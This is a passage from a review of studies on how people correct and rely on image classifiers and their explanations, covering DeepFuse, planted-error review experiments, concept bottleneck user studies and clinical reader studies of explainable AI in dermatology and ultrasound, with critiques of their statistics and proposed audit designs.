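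Black fill is harder to justify for retinas than zero fill is for wafers, because a healthy retina has no black patches with straight or jagged edges. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their masks may create unrealistic patterns and suggest filling the gaps with plausible retina. Blur would be an easy second test, but it would affect concepts differently because it erases thin vessels and leaves the optic disc visible as a pale spot. The auditor would have to compare MedSAM and Qwen separately for each concept and each fill.

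## People correcting a classifier with the help of detected objects

Perturbation tests and heatmaps can show that a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, a tool that lets people correct this reliance. A correction in DeepFuse retrains the classifier, whereas intervening on a concept value changes one prediction.

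### From a heatmap to a correction

The user uploads a classifier and a set of images to DeepFuse, which makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image. Mask R-CNN, which recognises COCO's 80 everyday categories, names the objects in the highlighted areas. The user sees these object types in order of frequency and marks the relevant ones. For a classifier that tells men from women, the user would mark "person" but not "bicycle".

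DeepFuse then suggests whether each heatmap is reasonable, based on the objects it covers. The user can flip a wrong suggestion for one image or for a whole group. For each unreasonable heatmap, Mask R-CNN also supplies a boundary around the area that the classifier should have used, which the user accepts or redraws. Retraining takes a few hours and simultaneously reduces wrong labels and heatmaps that depart from the approved boundaries. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) similarly uses people's corrections to stop segmenters from relying on shortcuts.

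### Twelve developers and a green star

Sun and colleagues tested DeepFuse with 12 people who build image classifiers, eight of whom described themselves as experienced. The participants had to repair a classifier that labelled people in COCO photographs as male or female. The researchers had planted a fault in it by putting a green star in the top-left corner of a third of the training photographs of men and none of those of women. In the validation and test sets, every photograph of a woman had the star and no photograph of a man did, so a classifier that associated stars with men would usually mislabel the women.

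Participants corrected heatmaps for the 500 validation photographs and examined the retrained classifier the next day. The baseline was a classifier retrained without human corrections.

| Classifier | Accuracy | IoU of heatmap and person | Reasonable heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Retrained without corrections | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retrained with corrections (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

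Most of the accuracy gain came from retraining alone, and the corrections added about four points. The corrections had a larger effect on the heatmaps, but this is partly because the retraining rewards heatmaps that match the boundaries.

The paper reports a p-value below 0.00001 for the accuracy difference, but the test treats the single comparison classifier as 12 results. If corrections had no effect, that classifier would still come last among 13 by chance about 8% of the time (1/13). Several comparison runs would give a better estimate.

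Participants' boundaries covered only the validation photographs. In both these and the test photographs, a star appears only on images labelled "female". If the classifier also learned its labels from the validation photographs, it could have gained accuracy by reversing the shortcut instead of dropping it. Testing it on photographs without stars, or with stars on the men, would show which it did.

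The experiment also didn't include a classifier retrained on Mask R-CNN's unedited suggestions, so nobody can tell how much of the four points came from the participants and how much from the detector.

### Objects missing from the list

The green star isn't one of Mask R-CNN's 80 categories, so it could never appear on the list of detected objects. All 12 participants still recognised its effect, because a heatmap on a corner with no person in it is unreasonable whatever else is there.

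This would not work for a shortcut on the person's body. Suppose the classifier relies on a name badge, which the detector has no category for. The heatmap lies inside the person's outline, so DeepFuse suggests that it is reasonable, and the user has no "badge" to mark as irrelevant. If the detector misses the person, DeepFuse suggests that a good heatmap is unreasonable and has no boundary to offer. Such misses were probably rare in the study, because each photograph showed one clearly visible person and came from the dataset usually used to train Mask R-CNN.

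Some tools don't let people correct the detector's misses. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI*, readers could only confirm or discard a program's marks. The program missed six lesions, so no reader could find more than 84.6% of the lesions. However, all the readers had missed four of those six when working without the program, so the restriction reduced detection by less than the 84.6% limit suggests.

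A user may also accept a confident suggestion without checking it. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the correction stage, or three seconds per photograph if they covered all 500. In three seconds, a person can glance at a heatmap but can hardly examine an outline. Sun and colleagues report participants' ratings and the retrained classifiers' scores, but not how many suggestions were wrong or how many of the wrong ones participants accepted.

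Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, recorded how 120 crowdworkers edited a detector's boxes on driving photographs. Half saw plain boxes, and half saw borders coloured by the detector's uncertainty about each box's position. With each one-unit increase in log uncertainty, the odds that someone edited a box fell by 36% with plain borders and rose by 33% with coloured ones. People without the colour cue therefore tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the doubtful ones alone.

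The colours raised the average IoU only from 88.3% to 89.0%, compared with 86.9% for the detector alone. They also made people less likely to edit boxes marked as certain, which is harmful if the detector is confidently wrong. The colours can't flag missed objects, because these have no border to colour. The quality score covered only objects that already had a box, so the experiment provides no evidence about misses.

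### Planted errors in other review tasks

Researchers in other fields have measured how well reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting. Two rates are needed:

catch rate = wrong suggestions flagged / all wrong suggestions

false-alarm rate = correct suggestions flagged / all correct suggestions

Over-reliance is 1 minus the catch rate, so a reviewer can get a perfect score on it by flagging everything. The false-alarm rate therefore matters too, as Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) show in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. Five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans, some with a wrong safety margin around the treatment target. Two physicists missed every wrong margin. The other three caught them all, but correctly passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans whose margins were right.

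People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Those who had to supply the right number made fewer corrections than those who only had to flag the error, although their accuracy was no worse. DeepFuse may discourage corrections in the same way, because a user who calls a heatmap unreasonable must also approve or redraw a boundary.

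Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

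People may also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% of the cases where it was right.

If DeepFuse's users had the same catch and false-alarm rates, their review could make the suggestions worse. Suppose 50 of 500 suggestions are wrong. Users would correct 22 of them but also flip 45 of the 450 correct ones, leaving 73 errors. In general, if r is the share of suggestions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

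r × c > (1 − r) × f, or equivalently r > f / (c + f).

At these rates, review would help only if more than 18.5% of the suggestions were wrong. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious, which may not be true.

### A seeded test for DeepFuse

To run such a test, an auditor would take images in which people have already outlined the objects, and alter the detector's output for some of them. The auditor might remove a detected object from one image's output, mislabel an object in another, and extend an object's boundary into the background in a third. Most of the output should stay correct so that participants don't expect errors. DeepFuse would then record every suggestion a participant accepts, flips or redraws.

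*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) offers a model for deliberately including missed objects in a study. Untrained volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. A box marked the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent in 20. In a further experiment, volunteers missed fewer cancers overall, without raising more false alarms, when they searched each image before any boxes appeared. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) found that people still relied too much on the program when it showed no boxes, only a message such as "Cancer Present" beside the image.

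The test of DeepFuse therefore needs one group that sees the suggestions immediately, one that sees them only after making its own judgement, and one that never sees them. The third group is necessary because people also miss objects when they work without AI. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, found that people labelling solar panels in aerial images missed real panels more often than they marked false ones.

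If each group had 30 people and each person judged 20 planted errors, each group would produce 600 judgements. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 207 independent judgements. The margin of error for a catch rate near 50% would then be about seven points, which is small enough to find a serious problem.

The auditor should also measure how much the corrections improve the classifier. This requires retraining it on the altered suggestions, on the users' corrected versions and on the true outlines. If the resulting accuracies are A_altered, A_user and A_true, the share of the damage that users repaired is

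(A_user − A_altered) / (A_true − A_altered).

### Inspecting a detector in augmented reality

Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, built a system that can reveal objects a detector missed, provided the user has noticed and labelled them. The user wears a headset and walks around a real scene while the detector processes the camera's images. Red points appear on the surfaces that contribute to detecting a chosen class, such as "remote control". The user can also place a labelled 3D box around any object, and the system compares the detections with these boxes.

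Their first study had six participants with AI experience. They learned the system at a cluttered desk, with a detector for television remotes, and then inspected how another detector recognised groceries in a pantry. They thought aloud and answered questions afterwards. Several participants found likely causes of errors, such as objects on the desk that could pass for a remote, the text on a can of beans and a poster on the wall. The study was qualitative and had no comparison condition.

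In the second study, 16 other people with AI experience used both the 3D system and a 2D display of heatmaps on recorded images. Thirteen preferred the 3D system, and participants rated it more engaging but also more work, with an average workload score of 8.0 compared with 6.2 for the 2D display. Ratings of usability and trust did not differ significantly. One participant trusted the detector less after finding more problems with it. That is a sensible response to a faulty detector, so higher trust would not necessarily have been a better result.

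Neither study counted the weaknesses people found, so the preference for 3D doesn't show that 3D is better for auditing. The researchers could test this by training a detector with known faults, such as confusing beans with pet food or missing a can from one side, and counting how many faults people find with each display in the same amount of time.

### Guiding where a classifier looks

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, measured whether interaction helps people detect errors. Their classifier identifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with patches of training images. In the interactive version, users could choose which cells of a 7-by-7 grid the classifier compared and see its new answer. Users then accepted or rejected the original answer, which was wrong half the time.

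Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right in 72.68% of cases with fixed explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy was 60.13% and 59.39%, so they accepted about 40% of its wrong answers either way. Judging from the reported spread, the margin of error for the overall difference is roughly 5.6 points, so the study rules out a large benefit from interactivity but not a modest one.

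The results for the interactive version suggest why it helped so little.

| Original answer | Answer after the user's guidance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43% |

When the classifier changed its answer, people became more suspicious of the original. This made them 10 to 13 points less likely to accept wrong answers, but also 16 points less likely to accept right ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that the birds were mostly large and centred, so the classifier's attention seldom needed correcting. They expect corrections to help more in cluttered scenes.

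These results don't contradict the DeepFuse study, which measured the accuracy of a retrained classifier rather than of people's decisions. That study also used a classifier with a planted shortcut, so better attention could help much more.

A follow-up study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar et al., 2025), compared fixed explanations of bird classifications with three interactive kinds. Its 24 participants could filter out less important information, point at the explanation to connect parts of the bird with their names, or edit the bird and watch the explanation change. They preferred the pointing version to the fixed one, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly. Half found the editing version overwhelming, since six editable parts with two options each allow 64 birds. Yet six participants used the edits to correct a misreading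 of the fixed explanation. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study could not test whether interaction helps people find a real classifier's mistakes.

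## Controlled studies of whether concept explanations help people

Koh and colleagues, who introduced concept bottleneck models, found that correcting concepts made predictions more accurate. But in their test, a program copied the corrections from the dataset's true values. People may change the wrong concepts, or accept a prediction they should have rejected.

### Agreement, accuracy and over-reliance

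Suppose people make 100 decisions between two options, with advice from an AI that is right in 80 cases. They follow the advice in 76 of those 80 cases and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they agree with the AI 90% of the time. In the other 6 cases where it is wrong, they reject its answer and so choose the right one, which makes the team's accuracy 76 + 6 = 82%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that they follow, is 14/20 = 70%. Two other teams with the same AI show why a study should report agreement, accuracy and over-reliance.

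| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Agreement | Team accuracy | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the example | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| More sceptical team | 66 | 4 | 70% | 82% | 20% |
| Less careful team | 70 | 20 | 90% | 70% | 100% |

If a paper reports only agreement A, team accuracy T and the AI's own accuracy P, a reader can still work out over-reliance on a two-choice task:

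over-reliance = (A − T + 1 − P) / (2(1 − P)).

For the team in the example, this is (0.90 − 0.82 + 0.20)/0.40 = 0.70.

These figures don't show whether the AI helped. If similar people working alone were right in 85% of cases, the AI lowered the team's accuracy. The participants might also have made the same 14 mistakes without the AI. A study therefore needs a group without AI and another that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. It also needs a group that can see the concepts but not change them, to separate the effect of seeing concepts from the effect of correcting them.

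The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the behavioural measures in use, including accuracy, agreement, over-reliance and the switch fraction (how often people who first disagreed with the AI change to its answer). Trust is a common subjective measure, usually assessed by questionnaire, but it can't replace the behavioural measures because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may also raise trust.

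### Blackjack players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models with two kinds of user. In the larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model recommended moves. The model predicted concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, from a picture of the cards and then chose a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the score.

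The eight groups of players differed in the model and the display. One model recommended the right move for 98.9% of test images. The other did so for 81.3%, because the aces and sevens in its training cards had a different design. The table gives the players' average accuracy in per cent.

| Display | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Concepts shown | 91.0 | 81.4 |
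| Editable concepts, players who changed none | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Editable concepts, players who changed some | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Editable concepts and heatmaps, players who changed none | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Editable concepts and heatmaps, players who changed some | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Seeing concepts raised accuracy by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. Agreement with the model also rose, from 79.8% to 84.5% with the accurate model and from 70.4% to 73.9% with the inaccurate one. The p-values were 0.042 for accuracy and 0.036 for agreement, but both come from one-tailed tests for a change in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

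Letting players correct concepts had no clear additional benefit. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit a concept did so, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the others. The paper's summary lists 83.3% for players who made edits and 84.7% for those who didn't. These labels must be swapped, because every subgroup that made edits scored at least 83.4%. With the accurate model, players who could edit concepts did worse, whether or not they made edits, than players who could only look at them. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance.

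Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and report that corrections increased it. When players changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first recommendation in 76.7% of cases and with its last in 83.3%. But a player can change the concepts until the model recommends the move the player already wanted, which counts as agreement even though only the model's answer has changed. The paper's overall figure of 86.7% counts agreement with either the original or a later recommendation, so players who made changes had more chances to agree.

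With the accurate model, players made more errors by ignoring good advice than by over-trusting the model, the risk the paper warns about. Players who always followed the model would have been right about 99% of the time if it performed as well in the games as in testing. Everyone played the first game without AI, with an accuracy of 74.4%, but no separate group played the later games without it, so practice may account for part of the later improvement.

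The second study had 12 participants with dermatology training. Each judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the model was right about seven of them. All participants saw editable concepts such as "plaque", so the study can't isolate the effect of concepts. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

The participants were right in 78.3% of cases and agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 77.5%. By the formula above, they accepted about half of its wrong diagnoses. The study had no group working without AI, so nobody can tell how many of those mistakes the participants would have made anyway.

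Participants agreed with the first diagnosis for 65.6% of the photographs where they changed concepts, and for 81.8% of the rest. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections helped participants match their trust to the model's accuracy of 70%. But agreeing about as often as the model is right is useful only if people agree in the right cases, and those who made changes were hardly more accurate than those who didn't (78.6% against 78.0%). Participants may simply have edited the concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis.

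The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. Only 14 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study altered the diagnosis. The paper attributes this to people and the model relying on different concepts. Leakage could also contribute, because a correction may overwrite the hidden information.

### Adding a group without AI

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a larger experiment with the missing controls. Their final sample had 705 people in four groups: no AI, the predicted label only, the label with six concepts, and the label with six concepts that people could switch on or off. One task was to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other was to tell two sparrow species apart, using concepts such as "striped chest".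 Each person judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong, and received no feedback. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Concepts shown | 83 | 82 |
| Concepts editable | 83 | 83 |

For emails, all three kinds of AI support beat no AI, with no significant differences between them. For birds, only the two concept groups did significantly better than people without AI. The direct comparisons between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant, so these results don't prove that concepts are better than a label alone.

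The best evidence that showing concepts helps people comes from the emails the model misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, so over-reliance fell from 45% to 32%. The p-value was 0.047, and each group made fewer than 200 of these decisions because each person saw only two wrong predictions. Measuring over-reliance precisely requires many wrong predictions as well as many participants.

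In both tasks, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, the editable group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group became barely significant. But this exclusion removes the least engaged people from only one of the two groups. The researchers acknowledge the problem but report that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. That is only partly reassuring, because engagement may matter more in an unfamiliar task. A fairer analysis would keep everyone, or exclude people from every group by the same test, such as time spent.

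People changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. By the break-even formula used above for DeepFuse, such corrections improve the list of concepts only if more than 13% of the bird concepts, or 29% of the email concepts, are wrong. Some of the email "errors" may be matters of opinion, because two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on only 74% of them, compared with 90% for birds.

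Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three AI groups in either task. A study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in over-reliance on the AI in the email task.

The no-AI group for birds is a weaker control because the researchers excluded 130 of its members for failing attention checks and kept 85. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than average, which would make the AI's benefit look smaller.

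### Rating explanations of correct predictions

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, evaluated explanations using only ratings. Their model, PCBM-ReD, breaks CLIP's encoding of an image into concepts, much as SpLiCE does, and predicts the label from those concepts. They showed 39 volunteers ten images each, with the prediction and the top concepts. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 whether the concepts were visually identifiable, whether they "faithfully describe the image", and whether there was a clear causal relationship between explanation and prediction. PCBM-ReD scored higher overall than both a version without its concept filter and an older method, LaBo, although LaBo did better on food.

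Volunteers can answer the first two questions by looking at the image, since "faithfully" here means only that the description is true of the image. The third question is about the model, and volunteers can't answer it from the photograph and the list of concepts. For example, one sample explanation for "foxglove" includes "beautiful deep pink color". Volunteers can see the pink, but they can't see whether the model's score for "foxglove" would have fallen without it. They could judge only whether pink was a sensible reason, so their answers measure plausibility, as did the rankings of DSEG-LIME's explanations.

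Low ratings also don't reliably show that an explanation is unfaithful to the model. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, the paper lists "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" as the top concept. Volunteers would probably rate that as a poor description of the dog, but the model may have used that concept to classify it.

Gong and colleagues could answer the third question better with a calculation than with opinions. Because the last stage is linear, they could work out how much of the class score comes from the concepts shown. That share may be small, because the explanation shows three concepts and their settings keep at least 650 active for each image.

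The volunteers also saw only correct predictions, so the study could not measure over-reliance. A method that made every answer convincing, right or wrong, would have scored well.

### Earlier tests with wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *HIVE* why studies should include wrong predictions as well as right ones. They tested four explanation methods with 950 crowdworkers. On bird photographs, participants believed between 66% and 76% of the right predictions, depending on the method, and between 54% and 67% of the wrong ones. For Grad-CAM heatmaps, the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%, so a test with only right predictions might have made the heatmaps look successful.

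In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions with their explanations and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded in 71.2% of cases when the model was right but in only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Hiding the names also ruled out a useful comparison with a no-explanation condition, so the study shows that people believed many wrong predictions but not that the explanations caused this. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE also hid the activation values that some of the models use. This objection applies to the methods that compare an image with stored examples, but not to the Grad-CAM result.

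Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM heatmap located the object, as measured by IoU and other scores. A heatmap that better matches human-drawn boxes therefore may not change what people believe.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understood a model by asking 1,150 participants to predict its answers. Participants first studied images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. One comparison group trained without heatmaps, and another trained with heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model.

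In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the answers of a wolf and husky classifier that relied on the background, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps and 61.4% for people given unrelated heatmaps. These comparison groups make the result stronger evidence than the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. Heatmaps also helped with a leaf classifier, for which people in the last session correctly predicted 86.3% of answers with the best method and 78.6% without heatmaps. However, no method helped people predict when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

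The methods that did best on a deletion test were not the most useful to people. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If an ear is highlighted, for example, people can't tell whether its shape or its colour mattered.

Named concepts can supply that missing information, and the later results provide some support for this idea. Concepts reduced over-reliance on the model in the email task and may have helped in the bird task. But the problem HIVE found remained, since people with editable concepts still accepted 40% of the model's wrong answers about birds. Bogani and colleagues did not include a heatmap group, so whether concepts are better than heatmaps remains untested.

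### Varying the quality of the concepts

None of these studies varied the quality of a detector or segmenter behind the explanation. The closest is the blackjack experiment, where the two models identified 99.8% and 96.4% of the concepts correctly. But the accuracy of their recommendations also differed, by more than 17 percentage points, so the effect of worse concept identification can't be separated from the effect of worse advice.

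Bogani and colleagues examined the effect of wrong concepts when the predicted bird species was right. Among people who saw fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. Among those who could edit the concepts, the factor was 1.21. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither effect was significant alone. Each bird had at most two wrong concepts. The researchers did not assign the errors at random, so the birds with more errors may also have been harder to recognise.

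*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) deliberately varied the quality of handmade explanations for a simulated AI. The AI judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each decision with five image snippets of what it had supposedly recognised. The 33 participants rated its performance out of 100. They noticed gross errors, giving an average rating of 62.8 when the snippets matched the scene and 31.9 when they shared only a surface detail such as clothing. But they did not distinguish a consistent mistake from a reasonable generalisation. The average was 56.6 when the snippets all showed the same wrong action, such as standing instead of walking, and about the same (54.8) when they showed a harmless variety of actions.

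*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether people object when an AI appears to rely on the background. If all the example images share the background of the original photograph, the AI has probably used it. The 59 participants had watched a video explaining that too much similarity is a warning sign, yet their average ratings were 55.0 with a repeated background and 53.6 with varied ones. Only five people clearly preferred the varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the repeated one. Both studies measured ratings, so people's decisions might have shown more or less sensitivity.

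It is therefore unknown how accurate a detector has to be before its explanations help people, or whether a better one would reduce over-reliance. These studies also don't show whether people notice when an explanation leaves out an object, or whether a neat mask makes a wrong name more convincing. Better components could even increase over-reliance if people learn to trust the explanations and stop checking the label.

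Researchers could build three versions of the explanation for each photograph, using human-drawn masks, a good segmenter and a poor one, and randomly assign each person to one version. In a pipeline such as OCB, changing the masks can also change the label, so the comparison would have to use photographs that get the same label in all three versions, including enough wrong labels to measure over-reliance. This would isolate the effect of the explanation but leave out the photographs where the segmenter's mistakes do the most damage, so researchers should test those separately.

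## Clinicians and continued human checks in deployment

Most evidence about clinicians comes from reader studies, in which they judge stored images and no patient's care depends on the answer. These studies can show whether explanations help a group of doctors, but not how often a system will be wrong about a particular hospital's patients. The hospital has to keep checking the system after deployment to learn that.

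### Melanoma diagnosis in three phases

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) reports the first large reader study in dermatology of explanations that both name and locate the evidence. The classifier looks for features from a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and a nevus (an ordinary mole) if it doesn't. The explanation names the features and draws a polygon around each. Fourteen dermatologists had named and outlined the features in 3,611 images, so the concept labels were probably better than those a general-purpose detector would have supplied.

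The study took place in 2022, and 116 clinicians completed it. Each judged 15 images, about half of them melanomas, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. At least two weeks separated the phases. In the table, the averages for confidence and trust combine the paper's separate figures for certain and uncertain AI predictions.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
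|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | lower | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | not applicable | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Agreement with the AI | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis made clinicians significantly more accurate, but adding an explanation raised accuracy by only another 0.9 points, which could be chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians' confidence and trust rose significantly with the explanation. Over-reliance, measured as agreement with wrong diagnoses, may also have risen (95% interval for the change, −1.2 to +10.9 points).

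Average confidence and trust each rose by only about 3.5% in the paper's table, less than the reported gains of 12.25% and 17.52%. The reported gains are probably averages of each rating's percentage change, which exaggerate increases. If one rating rises from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (−50%), the average change is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

### Reader studies from 2025

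A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a significant gain. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis, and later diagnosed the same images with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Each image counts for 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 people, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

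The newer classifier was more accurate, and the system showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The dermatologists also did not rate their confidence or trust. Any of these differences could explain why the result was better than in the first study. Practice could also have contributed, because in both studies the explanations always came last. Showing the explanations first to half of the participants would have separated their effect from that of practice.

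The 2025 study also tracked eye movements. With explanations, dermatologists fixed their gaze on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. They may therefore check a wrong AI diagnosis less closely when they agree with it.

Explanations can affect individual clinicians differently. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations that compared parts of the scan with training images lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. With the explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to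 69%. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's own and not when it is worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, and the difference was again not significant. A hospital could use the same measure, but only if clinicians record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

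Clinicians can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025), four pathologists diagnosed slides in two tasks, with and without five similar cases for reference. The reference cases raised their confidence on both tasks, even for one pathologist whose accuracy fell on one task.

### Studies in working clinics

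Prospective evidence is scarce. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and classed only four as prospective clinical deployments. About two thirds of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians. Six explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong AI answers. Two of these had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one showed no effect.

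The four prospective studies also disagree. The review reports that 45 emergency physicians who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. But a three-centre study of narrowed neck arteries found that diagnoses improved. The review calls the emergency study the only real-time deployment, so the other three may have been closer to trials than to routine care.

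One of the four is especially relevant because its concepts depend on a segmenter. In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a concept bottleneck model for ultrasound with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024), which reports an earlier pilot with this type of model, explains that the model first segments the image into visual concepts and then scores properties related to the task.

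Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians in the six-hospital study found the segmentation explanations useful in 72.4% of cases. This figure measures perceived usefulness, not the accuracy of the outlines. Testing in the clinic revealed uses that testing on stored images would not have, such as judging the scanner operator's skill.

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI's accuracy with that of dermatologists in Germany, but it did not examine explanations or whether the AI changed treatment decisions.

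*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians asked for less detailed explanations than the developers had expected, and mostly consulted a graph of the predictions for each five-second window. For one infant, the system predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. Only the child's later development can show which assessment was correct, so a hospital's records should link each disagreement to the eventual outcome.

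Ud Din and colleagues found no study of how clinicians' reliance on explanations changes over time. Doctors might learn when to distrust a system, or they might stop looking at its explanations.

### Who reviews, and what they record

Hospitals can learn from cases where clinicians override the AI. But if a clinician accepts a wrong explanation, no override appears in the log, so someone who did not treat the patient has to review a sample that includes accepted cases.

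*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small review in breast imaging. A radiologist who did not know the true diagnoses reviewed 20 cases that a separate investigator had drawn at random. The radiologist scored whether the system had interpreted each concept correctly, whether it had combined the concepts logically, and whether the final category followed from the clinical guideline. With separate scores, a developer can tell a wrong concept from a wrong conclusion drawn from correct concepts.

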